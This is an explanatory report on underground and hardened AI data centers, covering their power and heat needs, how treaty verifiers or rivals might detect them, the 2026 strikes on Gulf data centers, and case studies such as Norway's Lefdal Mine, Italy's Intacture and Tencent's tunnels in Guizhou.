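# Underground and Hardened AI Compute Sites and How They Can Be Detected

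## What underground compute is and why its visibility matters

Underground AI compute is artificial intelligence hardware housed inside rock or soil, in an old mine, a purpose-built tunnel, or a pit that has been dug and covered over. Operators in the United States, China and Europe already keep ordinary data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. The clusters that train the leading AI models are larger and draw as much electricity as a city. A state might consider putting such a cluster inside a mountain to protect it from missiles or hide it from rivals. Several proposals for governing AI depend on how much an outsider could still see or measure, which is a question of physics and engineering as well as espionage.

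### Why a training cluster needs so much electricity

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers by running data through the model and correcting its errors. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Wasil, Reed and colleagues estimate in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that training each of the most powerful systems of that year took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, a plausible rate in practice, one chip would need about 800 years to train such a system.

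Developers therefore link thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Each accelerator handles a share of the data or the model and exchanges results with the others over a fast network, and this cycle repeats for weeks or months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

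An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its 80 billion transistors work as switches, and each change of state charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. For a chip with total capacitance C, supply voltage V and clock frequency f, of which a fraction α switches in each cycle, the power that the switching takes is approximately

P ≈ α C V² f

The electricity a computer draws turns into heat in the resistance of its circuits. An electric motor turns most of its energy into motion, and an aluminium smelter stores part of its energy in the metal, but a computer outputs only information, which leaves the building as light. Each optical fibre carries a few milliwatts, so even ten thousand fibres would carry away only tens of watts.

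Server processors, memory, network switches, pumps and transformers add to the load. Facility power is all the electricity a site draws, for chips, cooling and losses, and nearly all of it leaves as heat. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) delivers 80 MW to its computers and uses the other 20 MW for cooling and losses. Better cooling equipment lowers the PUE and frees power for more chips, but a site that draws 100 MW still has to release about 100 MW of heat.

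This report illustrates these quantities with two hypothetical sites, the 100 MW example and the 1 GW example, each named for the facility power it draws. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of everything else on the site, the smaller site could run about 70,000 of them and the larger about 700,000. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the same power would support more H100-equivalents. Running continuously for a year, the 100 MW example would use about 876 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

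Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, is a real counterpart to the larger example. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) puts its cost at $30 billion. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Wall Street Journal, in Hindustan Times) cites a higher estimate for AI data centers in general, at least $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, even the 100 MW example would cost at least $5 billion. Frontier-scale, the size that developers now use to train the most capable models, keeps rising, so both examples will soon rank lower against it.

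### Protection, hidden location and hidden purpose

Builders go underground for several reasons, which discussions of AI bunkers often conflate. One is protection: a hardened site is built to survive attack, but it need not be secret. For example, the location of the American command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado is public knowledge, which doesn't reduce the protection the granite above it provides.

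Hiding a site's location is a different aim, and it fails once an outsider can mark the place on a map. Hiding its purpose is a separate aim, because outsiders who know about the mountain, the road and the power line may still mistake the site for a mine, a military headquarters or a commercial server hall.

Specialists in underground facilities distinguish detection (learning that a facility exists) from characterization (learning what it does). An analyst may find a tunnel entrance on one clear satellite image but remain unsure for years about what lies behind it, and a defector may describe a program in detail without being able to say where it is.

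An AI cluster's power use and heat may not reveal what it is being used for. A cluster that trains a forbidden model can draw similar power and shed similar heat to one that answers questions for a permitted chatbot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges it difficult to classify what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspector. That judgment concerns data centers whose location the inspector already knows, and the task can only be harder when the inspector is outside a mountain that hides the site.

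A signature is any effect of a site that an outsider can observe or measure. A residual signature is one that remains even when the site is underground. Rock hides the building, which is the most obvious signature, but leaves others, such as heat.

### Who needs to find such a site

The question comes up most often in work on treaties. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Wasil and colleagues say this evidence would have to expose unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. They also want warnings to be reliable and to arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. If a bunker were discovered only after its model was finished, the warning would come too late.

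*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes two tasks for a verifier. The first is to check that declared uses of large-scale compute are what their owners claim. The second is to establish that no undeclared uses exist, by accounting for all the work of known data centers and then confirming that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Large-scale here means thousands of AI chips used over several months, far less than the 100 MW example. Without a check for hidden compute, close monitoring of declared sites might only push violations elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the need to account for undeclared compute.

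People disagree about how to close this gap. Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing as one of the national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites and other sensors used to check another state's conduct without that state's help. They extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial records. They call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of computing hardware is hard to mask, but they also list underground construction as a way to evade remote sensing. Both can be true because an underground site must still release its heat, though where and in what form it does so may make the heat hard to recognize.

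Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Covert data centers may be difficult to detect, and improved methods of distributed training let many separate sites train a model together. Only a few firms make advanced accelerators, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Inspectors could count the chips at a starting date and use cameras to make sure none left, or new chips could attest to their location. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger layers of verification, which range from security features inside chips to interviews with staff.

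The weak point of chip tracking is the starting count. Tracking would miss accelerators that a state acquired before the count or smuggled past it, so physical searches would still matter. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each site would draw only about 7 MW, so evidence that a 100 MW bunker is conspicuous would not show that a network of small sites is too.

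States that want to deter rivals from seeking AI dominance also have a reason to look for these sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. To threaten a physical strike, a rival must know where the cluster is and have some way of disabling it.

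The two groups would need different things. A treaty could work with a hardened data center that its owner declares and opens to inspectors, but the rock around it would weaken a threat of attack. A hidden data center would defeat both the treaty and the threat. Because the threat of sabotage gives even owners with nothing to conceal a reason to build underground, construction inside a mountain is weak evidence of bad faith.

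### The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

That motive became much more concrete in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported that "objects" had hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to Daily Sabah's *AWS flags power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid strikes*. Late on 2 March, AWS said that drones had directly struck two data centers in the UAE and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The company described structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out the fires, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), written with the Associated Press.

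Banking, payment and delivery services in the region failed. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that no one was believed to have deliberately aimed air strikes at data centers in a conflict before. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and linked it to such centers' role in supporting enemy military activity. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

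In April a second AWS zone in Bahrain went down. The interior ministry confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's facility, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* linked the fire to an Iranian strike. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that the claim was unverified. By September AWS had acknowledged that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

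The UAE responded by reconsidering its largest AI project, a 5 GW campus of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. Six anonymous sources told Reuters the country was revising its plans, and four of them said the single 26-square-kilometer site would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. Officials were considering putting some of the data centers underground and housing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. However, G42, the Emirati firm that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described the revision as unfinished.

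Cost may not stop such plans. A seller of bunker space told Semafor (*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that new hardened underground data centers in the United States cost more than $2,000 per square foot. He has an interest in the subject, but even at his price, the chips would also be a very large expense.

Everything publicly known about the Emirati plan concerns protection, and people who knew about the plan told the press before anyone had reported any digging. Stargate UAE's location did not stay secret either. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the complex was near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that had not been public. Stargate UAE was a surface construction site in flat desert, so the episode doesn't show how well a mountain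 could hide a site.

The strikes also drew attention to equipment outside the server halls. According to Kahn, data centers depend on exposed cooling units and generators, and losing these can take a site offline without a direct hit on the halls. An underground site still has to release its heat into the air, water or surrounding rock, and bring in electricity or fuel. Defenders need to protect the places where heat leaves and electricity or fuel enters, and outside observers can look for them.

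### What a site needs, and who looks for it

A hidden cluster has to meet a chain of physical needs, and each need gives a different observer something to work with.

| What the site needs | What outsiders can look for | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Existing mines, caverns and tunnels large enough for the equipment | Geologists, mining authorities, analysts of maps and archives |
| Excavation | Spoil (the rock and soil that digging removes), adits (near-horizontal tunnel entrances), new roads | Analysts of satellite photographs and of synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground through cloud and at night |
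| Heat rejection | Warm exhaust air, vapor, warmed water, cooling equipment | Operators of thermal-infrared sensors, monitors of rivers and lakes |
| Power | Transmission lines, substations, generators, fuel deliveries | Imagery analysts, grid specialists |
| Operation | Accelerator purchases, spare parts, staff, communications | Customs and financial investigators, intelligence services, whistleblowers |

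These signatures differ in timing as well as form. Excavation can begin years before the first accelerator arrives, and most of its traffic ends when the digging does. Heat and power demand last as long as the cluster runs, but they reach full strength only once it is working. By then, a treaty partner may have lost the early warning that Wasil and colleagues ask for. A spoil heap gives earlier notice than warm exhaust but less indication of what the site is for. Chip purchase records can point to an AI cluster without showing where it is.

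## Commercial data centers in mines and bunkers

Companies have rented out computer space inside mountains and old mines since at least 1996. They advertise their underground locations, so these sites provide little evidence of how long a secret one would stay hidden. They are more useful for showing what an underground data center needs from the surface and how much power operators have supplied to one so far.

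*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes underground data centers as an expensive niche that doesn't suit every customer or region. Most projects reuse existing underground space. The table lists the best-known examples in Europe and the United States. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Site | Former use | Depth | Power | Cooling | Opened as a data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
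| Lefdal Mine, Norway | Olivine mine | 60 m below sea level, 700 m inside the mountain | About 40 MW online, 40 MW under construction | Fjord water | 2017 |
| Green Mountain, near Stavanger, Norway | NATO ammunition store | – | – | Fjord water | 2013 |
| Pionen, Stockholm, Sweden | Civil defense bunker from 1943 | About 30 m | – | – | 2008 |
| Mount10, Switzerland | Two nuclear bunkers | – | – | – | 1996 |
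| Iron Mountain, Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | About 67 m | – | Water from an underground lake | – |
| Kansas City sites, Missouri and Kansas | Limestone mines | – | – | – | – |
| Intacture, Italy | Dolomite mine, still working | About 100 m | 0.8 MW at first, 6 MW at full size | Free cooling for about 75% of the year, closed water circuit | 2026 |

A wartime bunker such as Pionen has a fixed and fairly small volume. Limestone mines are much roomier. In Pennsylvania and around Kansas City, miners cut wide, level rooms and left pillars of stone to hold up the roof, and data centers rent space there alongside warehouses and archives. Lefdal and Intacture have the fullest public records, and together they cover the two ways to get underground space, moving into an old mine and digging new rooms.

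### Lefdal Mine

Lefdal is a former olivine mine beside a fjord on Norway's west coast, between the towns of Måløy and Nordfjordeid. Its layout suits computers well. According to Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine*, an entry in a data center directory, a spiral road 1,300 meters long, 14 meters wide and 8.5 meters high connects six levels. On each level, a main passage called the "Avenue" opens onto side chambers called "Streets", which run an average of 100 meters into the rock. The 75 chambers have a total floor area of about 120,000 square meters, an average of 1,600 square meters each.

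According to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), which first ran in the trade magazine DatacenterDynamics, Level 1 holds the power and network equipment, and Level 3 is 300 meters long and has 14 streets. The operator builds each 10 to 15 MW data hall as a separate building inside the rock, and the halls share power, cooling and network connections.

Seawater from the fjord cools the data center. Pipes draw it from deep enough that it stays near 8°C all year and carry it through heat exchangers, where it absorbs heat from a separate freshwater circuit before returning to the fjord. The salt water never reaches the computers. The chilled fresh water runs under the floors of the halls. Units next to some racks use it to cool air, which is enough for about 50 kW per rack. Denser racks, up to 300 kW, take liquid directly to the hardware. The warmed fresh water then returns to the exchangers.

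ABB, which supplied electrical equipment, says the data center lies below sea level and so doesn't need high-capacity pumps to lift seawater to the heat exchangers. The cooling system doesn't rely on evaporation, so no vapor rises from cooling towers.

Each heat exchanger can remove 7.5 MW of heat, so the twelve on Level 3 can remove 90 MW. The operator plans 80 MW of capacity for that level and guarantees a PUE of 1.15. If the 80 MW counts only customers' equipment, as is usual in the industry, facility power would be 92 MW. Level 3 would then be almost the size of the 100 MW example.

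The operator also hopes to pipe warm water to a salmon hatchery, which would take only 20 to 25 percent of the heat and was still awaiting approval in late 2025. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* nonetheless claims that the site already reuses all its heated water.

Accounts of the mine's current power use conflict. BeBeez reported that 80 MW was in use at the end of 2025. In March 2026, 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that was buying a majority stake, reported 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction. It also said that data center capacity took up one of the mine's six levels. 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a merger filing to the Norwegian competition authority in July, rounds the figures to 40 MW online and 40 MW under construction. It describes the 80 MW as reserved, which probably explains BeBeez's higher figure.

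The operator plans to expand much further. It has allotted 120 MW to Level 2 and hopes to add 200 MW on Level 4, which would bring the total to 400 MW. In April 2023 it connected the mine to the regional 132-kilovolt network through two supplies that can each be expanded to 200 MW. If each supply must be able to carry the whole site when the other fails, the site can draw at most 200 MW, and the later phases would need a larger connection.

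The mine's most prominent machine is Olivia, which its manufacturer, HPE (2025), calls Norway's most powerful supercomputer. It belongs to Sigma2, the state company that provides computing for Norwegian research. Sigma2's *Meet Olivia* describes a 400-square-meter hall for Olivia and later national supercomputers. Olivia has 304 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation, and 64,512 ordinary processor cores. It sustained 13.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the standard supercomputer benchmark while drawing 219 kW, and Sigma2's *Olivia makes an international mark* reports that it ranked 22nd in the world for energy efficiency.

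Olivia is tiny by the standards of commercial AI. It draws 219 kW, about half a percent of the 40 MW Lefdal has online, and the 100 MW example would hold some 230 times as many accelerators. Lefdal's other tenants are presumably much larger. According to 3i Group's filing, Lefdal serves AI developers who train large language models, and 40 MW could power about 30,000 H100s. That number is well above Baker and colleagues' threshold for large-scale compute, so a converted mine can already hold a cluster that treaty verifiers would want to know about.

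Lefdal is hard to notice from outside. Its chief commercial officer told DatacenterDynamics "we're hidden" and said that no local resident had ever complained about it. Although the site is out of sight, it has a high-voltage connection, about 47 employees, and agreements with the local police and fire departments. A merger filing prompted by a change of shareholders also gives its capacity and the percentage of its clients headquartered in each main country.

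### Intacture

The Intacture data center, in the Non Valley of northern Italy, opened in June 2026 in newly dug rooms inside a working dolomite mine. The provincial government's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (Provincia autonoma di Trento, 2026) gives the dimensions. The server rooms lie about 100 meters deep. Workers removed 63,000 cubic meters of rock and created two operational galleries, 12 meters wide and 7 meters high, which extend for 170 meters. A 40-meter vertical shaft connects the server rooms to offices on the surface, presumably where the ground is lower than it is directly above the rooms.

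Trentino DataMine, the company that owns the site, is a partnership between the University of Trento and four local firms. It formed in September 2023, finished the excavation in 2024 and had installed a computing cluster by December 2025. The project cost more than €50 million, including €18.4 million in public recovery money.

That money has bought a small data center. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported in April 2026 that Intacture provided 800 kW and would grow to 6 MW, the province's figure for full operation. Even then it would draw 6 percent as much power as the 100 MW example. The province says that the steady 12°C rock and the Alpine climate allow "free cooling" (shedding heat without running refrigeration machinery) for about three quarters of the year. The closed water circuit consumes no water, and the PUE is below 1.25.

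ServerNews also reported that the builders laid 15 km of tunnels, citing DatacenterDynamics, and ServerNews repeated the figure in June. The volume of rock rules it out. Spread over 15 km, the excavated rock would leave a cross-section of

63,000 m³ ÷ 15,000 m = 4.2 m²

which is a passage about 2 meters wide and 2 meters high. The galleries that the province describes have a cross-section of 84 square meters, and at that size the same volume of rock makes only 750 meters of tunnel.

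The 15 km figure almost certainly refers to the older mine, part of which has served for years as a cold store for the Melinda apple growers. Riciputi's *Journey in the Melinda underground storage*, a photo report of a press visit in April 2019, described the mine as having "over 15 km of tunnels" four years before Trentino DataMine existed. FreshPlaza's earlier *Melinda apples now stored underground* gives 17 km on three levels.

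The two galleries account for less than half of the official 63,000 cubic meters of excavated rock. Their combined volume is about 28,600 cubic meters if each is 170 meters long, and half that if 170 meters is their combined length. Access passages could make up some of the difference, as could a spare tunnel that, according to 9colonne's *Italy's first underground mine data center opens in Trentino*, the builders have already dug for future growth. The province may also have measured the rock as loose rubble, which takes up more room than solid rock. When scaling up from Intacture to a larger site, the 63,000 cubic meters is therefore better treated as the rock removed for the whole project, including whatever lies outside the server rooms.

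Intacture caused a lot of local argument for a 6 MW site. *Engineers Versus Peasants?* (Orlandi, 2025) followed the dispute through interviews and public meetings. The local press announced the project in November 2022, ten months before the company existed. A provincial law already let businesses use mined-out space for purposes other than mining, so the underground part had a legal basis. The dispute was mainly over the surface buildings, which the company wanted to put on land that two hamlets owned collectively, including about 17,000 square meters of woodland. Around 50 residents organized to appeal against the sale. They lost, but in May 2024 the company moved the buildings to private plots. Other people in the valley worried about water, noise and electromagnetic pollution.

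### What remains on the surface

More than 80 percent of Intacture's area is underground, but it still needs surface buildings and a connection to the fiber-optic route through the Non Valley. The conflict in the valley was largely about the part above ground. Lefdal needs seawater pipes, two high-voltage supplies and lines from six network companies. Pionen has backup diesel engines of a kind built for German submarines, which need an air supply and an exhaust outlet when used in a bunker. Miller notes that a single entrance road leads to the Boyers site.

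Everything inside must also pass through the entrances, and AI hardware is getting bulkier. Lefdal's managers expect that within three or four years suppliers will deliver racks as complete units on skids 3 meters wide and 6 meters long, weighing about 16 tonnes. They are planning wider doors and stronger floors.

Commercial sites also generate extensive paperwork. Lefdal's owners needed clearance from a competition authority, and Intacture's had to account for all of its public subsidy. A government that wanted secrecy could avoid press tours, land sales and merger filings, but its site would still need electricity, cooling and an entrance.

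### Why the sites are small

Lefdal has by far the largest confirmed capacity in the table, but the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster would draw about 25 times as much power as the mine has online. This could be because large data centers are impractical to build in rock, or because few customers have wanted one underground.

The evidence suggests that a lack of customers has limited growth at Lefdal. Electronic Design's *Mining for Data?* described an original plan for 300 containers of computers with up to 45 MW of cooling, growing to 1,500 containers and 200 MW. By 2021, when UBS arranged a €50 million loan to expand the site, capacity had reached 20 MW. Nine years after opening, the mine still operates at slightly less than the capacity planned for its first phase, and most of its levels hold no computers.

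Norwegian demand has meanwhile gone elsewhere. 3i Group's filing puts data center capacity in Norway at 3,408 MW, with operators queuing for another 5,500 MW. Three of Lefdal's competitors each have more than 100 MW under construction, and another firm is building a 300 MW facility. 3i wrote the filing to persuade a regulator that Lefdal is too small to threaten competition, so it had a reason to stress the size of rivals, but the gap between them and Lefdal is too wide for that to matter much.

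Location probably matters more than building costs. A developer can put a surface building wherever the grid has spare power, but can only convert a mine where one already exists. High building costs are not an obvious explanation, since UBS claimed that Lefdal's construction cost per megawatt was 30 to 50 percent below the industry standard. UBS was a lender promoting its own deal, but savings are plausible where miners have already dug the rooms.

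FreshPlaza gives the galleries in Intacture's mine as 17 km long and 15 meters wide, which works out to about 255,000 square meters of floor, twice Lefdal's. Some of that space stores apples, wine and cheese, and miners still work there, but space can hardly be limiting the data center to 6 MW. The owners opened with 800 kW and a spare tunnel, which suggests that they are waiting for customers. However, they chose to dig new rooms even though the mine has kilometers of old ones, so a mine's volume overstates the space that is ready for computers.

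The surrounding rock limits the space in old bunkers, which were sized for people and military equipment. When Bahnhof, the Swedish internet provider that runs Pionen, decided to expand underground, it took on a second bunker, in Gothenburg.

The size of these sites is therefore a poor guide to what engineers could build, and equally weak evidence that a much larger site would work. No site in the table is known to have run at 100 MW, and the one approaching that level is next to a fjord more than 500 meters deep. A mine without cold water nearby could run out of cooling capacity long before it ran out of floor space.

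### Designs that exist only on paper

The strikes in the Gulf have given vendors a new argument for going underground. Some of the projects now in preparation are conventional. ServerNews mentions that the Belgian company Cegeka is investing an initial €40 million in an underground data center in Limburg, and that Scandinavian Data Centers plans to build at a former underground military factory in Sweden. Two American proposals are more ambitious.

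In October 2026, Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure for the American military, announced a partnership with Armada, a maker of modular data centers. Traysar has presented a truck-based drilling platform called Terminus, and Armada sells modules of up to 10 MW. According to ServerNews, the companies intend to explore placing modules underground and linking them in a network so that critical work never depends on one site. ServerNews does not mention any modules they have already installed underground.

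The idea matters for detection because the sites would be small. One 10 MW module would supply more than enough power for a 5,000-chip site of the kind that worries Scher and Thiergart, and ten would match the 100 MW example. But Armada's modules have so far operated on the surface, and buried ones would still need power and cooling.

Later that month, The Renaissance System launched the other proposal, a design for an underground data center with up to 1,000 MW of computing load, a hundred times the power of Armada's largest module. It would occupy 30 acres and run without grid electricity or municipal water. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, reports that these figures are design targets that nobody has verified in the field. The company, founded in 2026, hopes to sign its first commercial agreement in Virginia in early 2027 if it finds investors and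 obtains permits.

Thirty acres is about 121,000 square meters, almost exactly Lefdal's floor area, and even the most optimistic plan for Lefdal comes to 400 MW. Stacking several floors on the same footprint could provide the missing space, but the power would be harder to supply. Including cooling and losses, the site would need more electricity than the 1 GW example, and without a grid connection it would have to generate all of it on site.

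## Mountain data centers in Guizhou and the East Data West Computing program

Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, has run a large data center in tunnels under a hill in China's southwestern province of Guizhou since 2018. Guizhou is also a hub of East Data West Computing, a national program that moves computing inland from the crowded coast. Most of the province's big data centers are ordinary buildings on the surface, so the Tencent site and the program don't show that China is moving its AI into mountains.

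### Moving computing west

The government launched the program on 17 February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) places it in a series of national transfer projects, the first three of which moved water, electricity and gas across the country. Much of the demand for computing comes from the developed east, while the west has more renewable power, lower temperatures and cheaper land.

The program has eight regional hubs, which contain ten data center clusters. Four hubs serve the urban regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have one cluster each. Guizhou's cluster is in Gui'an New Area, a development zone beside the provincial capital, Guiyang.

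*视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (CCTV News, 2026), a state television report, says urgent computing jobs go to the east and less urgent ones to the west. Chatbot users notice delays, but models can be trained far from their users. Chongqing, for example, sends data 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang to train large models using wind and solar power. Chinese companies therefore have a commercial reason to put training clusters in remote provinces, so a remote location is not suspicious in itself.

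China had 2.45 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of July 2026, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026). One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak of one H100, so the total is roughly 2.45 million H100-equivalents. More than 85 percent of the capacity was in the eight hubs and three newer zones where computing and electricity supply are planned together. The total had been 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*.

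These figures measure operations rather than numbers of chips. am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* cites the National Energy Administration as reporting that China had 42 clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each by the end of 2025. Those clusters would hold more than 420,000 accelerators. All of China's computing centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of about 19 GW. The 1 GW example would add about 5 percent to that average.

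Accounts of how much of this capacity is in use differ widely. Hanso cites a 2025 finding by a Beijing telecommunications association that the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were using only 34 to 41 percent of their racks. Local governments had built ahead of demand, leased lines to the east were expensive, and some software did not run on the hardware in the west. Many centers ended up storing data instead of processing it. By contrast, the provincial newspaper Guizhou Daily claims in *算力向西 活力奔涌* (2026) that customers use more than 96 percent of Guizhou's computing capacity.

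Both figures could be accurate, because the servers in a hall with mostly empty racks can still be busy. The newspaper's figure is also more recent and comes from an article promoting the province. Electricity data support at least part of the claimed recovery. Data centers in Gui'an used 52 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian* (2026). Cloud computing companies in Zhongwei used 82 percent more, according to People's Daily's *上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3% 三个视角看电力供需新变化* (2026).

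### Why companies chose Guizhou

Guizhou began planning data center clusters in 2013, nine years before the national program. People's Daily Online's *Computing services revenue exceeds 80 bln yuan in SW China's Guizhou* (2026) attributes the province's success to a cool climate, abundant energy and stable geology. The average temperature is about 15°C, so operators need less refrigeration. The province has plenty of hydropower, and also wind and solar power. A Huawei manager told Guizhou Daily that computing in Guiyang costs about 30 percent less than on the coast.

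Government policy helped too. Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces at the time, offered data center companies tax breaks and cheap electricity, as DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes. It also had empty land. Most of these advantages apply equally to data centers built above ground.

Guizhou Daily says that the province is far from earthquake zones, that its karst is naturally strong, and that cave data centers there are designed to last 100 years. Karst is terrain where water has dissolved limestone into caves and sinkholes. Natural caves can save some digging, but karst also contains hidden cavities and paths for water, so engineers still have to examine each hill. Chinese planners had experience building in such terrain from the Third Front, a Mao-era program that moved industry inland.

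### Tencent's Seven Stars tunnels

Tencent's Seven Stars site (Qixing in Chinese) began trial operation on 28 May 2018, according to TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018). The site covers 47 to 51 hectares, depending on the account, and includes more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels, about a quarter of the floor area of Lefdal's chambers. The tunnels run into a hill 100 meters high and combine natural caves with new excavation. Each of the five entrances is about 15 meters high and has two floors.

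Tencent designed the center for 300,000 servers, but most would be outside the tunnels. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the tunnels can hold one-sixth of the total, or about 50,000. Zhang's *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* mistakenly places all 300,000 in the caverns. These numbers are capacities, so far fewer servers could be installed.

Vertiv, an American equipment company, designed and installed the electrical and cooling systems in the tunnels. According to its case study, *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, engineers scanned the finished tunnels with lasers to get their exact dimensions. Factories then built the power, cooling and server equipment into containers sized to fit the tunnels and the roads leading to them. Crews stacked and connected the containers on site. This method reduces the skilled work needed underground.

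The data center uses indirect evaporative cooling. Warm air from the servers passes along one side of a heat exchanger and outside air along the other. When the outside air is too warm to provide enough cooling alone, the system sprays water, which absorbs heat as it evaporates. The two streams of air never mix, so dust and moisture stay away from the servers. Vertiv gives a minimum design PUE of 1.10 and says the system uses 27 percent less energy than conventional chilled water. Tencent expected outside air to provide enough cooling for 70 percent of the year.

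Tencent's descriptions of the site don't include its power draw. If an ordinary server draws 400 watts, a full set of 50,000 would draw 20 MW, or 22 MW with cooling and losses at the design PUE. By this rough estimate, the tunnels would draw about a fifth as much power as the 100 MW example, though power draw varies a lot between servers.

### Foxconn's wind tunnel

Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones, had already built a smaller tunnel data center near Guiyang. It unveiled the site in 2014, according to Digitimes' *Foxconn builds green tunnel-like data center in southwestern China*. Manufacturing Digital's *How Apple Manufacturer Foxconn Plans to Go Green* describes a north-south tunnel through a hill and a data center of 2,160 square meters. The tunnel has room for 12 containers of 504 servers each, or 6,048 servers, which would need about 2.4 MW at 400 watts per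 server.

The tunnel channels natural wind past the containers. Foxconn told Digitimes that the servers needed no extra air conditioning and that the center used 30 to 35 percent less power than an average one. WGBH's *A remote Chinese province uses its climate* (2017) places the wind tunnel between two mountains, so it is uncertain how much of it lies in solid rock. Regardless, the tunnel has to stay open to the wind to cool the servers, which makes it a poor bunker.

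### The surface campuses

Huawei's largest data center stands in the open near Tencent's hill. Reporters who visited in July 2026 found European-style buildings with a clock tower, an arched bridge and a constant low hum, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*. Huawei also planned a facility in karst caves, according to a 2018 provincial government account. State television that year showed a hill where no digging was yet visible. It is unclear whether Huawei built the facility.

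Apple moved its Chinese customers' stored data to a partner in Guizhou in 2018, and People's Daily Online lists Apple among the companies with large data centers in Gui'an. China's three state telecom carriers also have campuses there. China Telecom's was the first data center in the province to start operating and has grown from two buildings to 15. The published details for China Mobile come from a promotional text that Kosmo carried, and those for China Unicom come from a supplier's promotional case study, *China Unicom Guizhou chooses Huawei's Modular Data Center Infrastructure*.

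| Surface campus | Servers | Cooling | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 600,000 planned in 2017 | Filtered outside air, which leaves through the roof | 1.12 |
| China Telecom | 135,000 | – | Below 1.2, according to China Daily (2025) |
| China Mobile | – | No compressors when it is colder than 14°C, nearly half the year | 1.196 |
| China Unicom | – | – | 1.3 |

Huawei's 1.12 is almost as low as the best design figure for Tencent's tunnels, so the low energy use at both sites comes mainly from Guizhou's cool air, and putting servers inside a hill saves little extra energy. Rock conducts heat slowly, and the layer around a full server hall would soon warm up, which is why Tencent's design relies on outside air. State television nonetheless credits the "natural coolness" of the caves with keeping Gui'an's computers running.

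The region's electricity use is also public. The Gui'an grid bureau reported that data operations used 1.93 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 440 MW. That is about 16 MW for each of Gui'an's 27 large data centers, and the entire cluster uses less than half as much power as the 1 GW example. The bureau also reported that the grid connection for a new Bank of Communications data center has two dedicated lines and a transformer capacity of 94,000 kilovolt-amperes.

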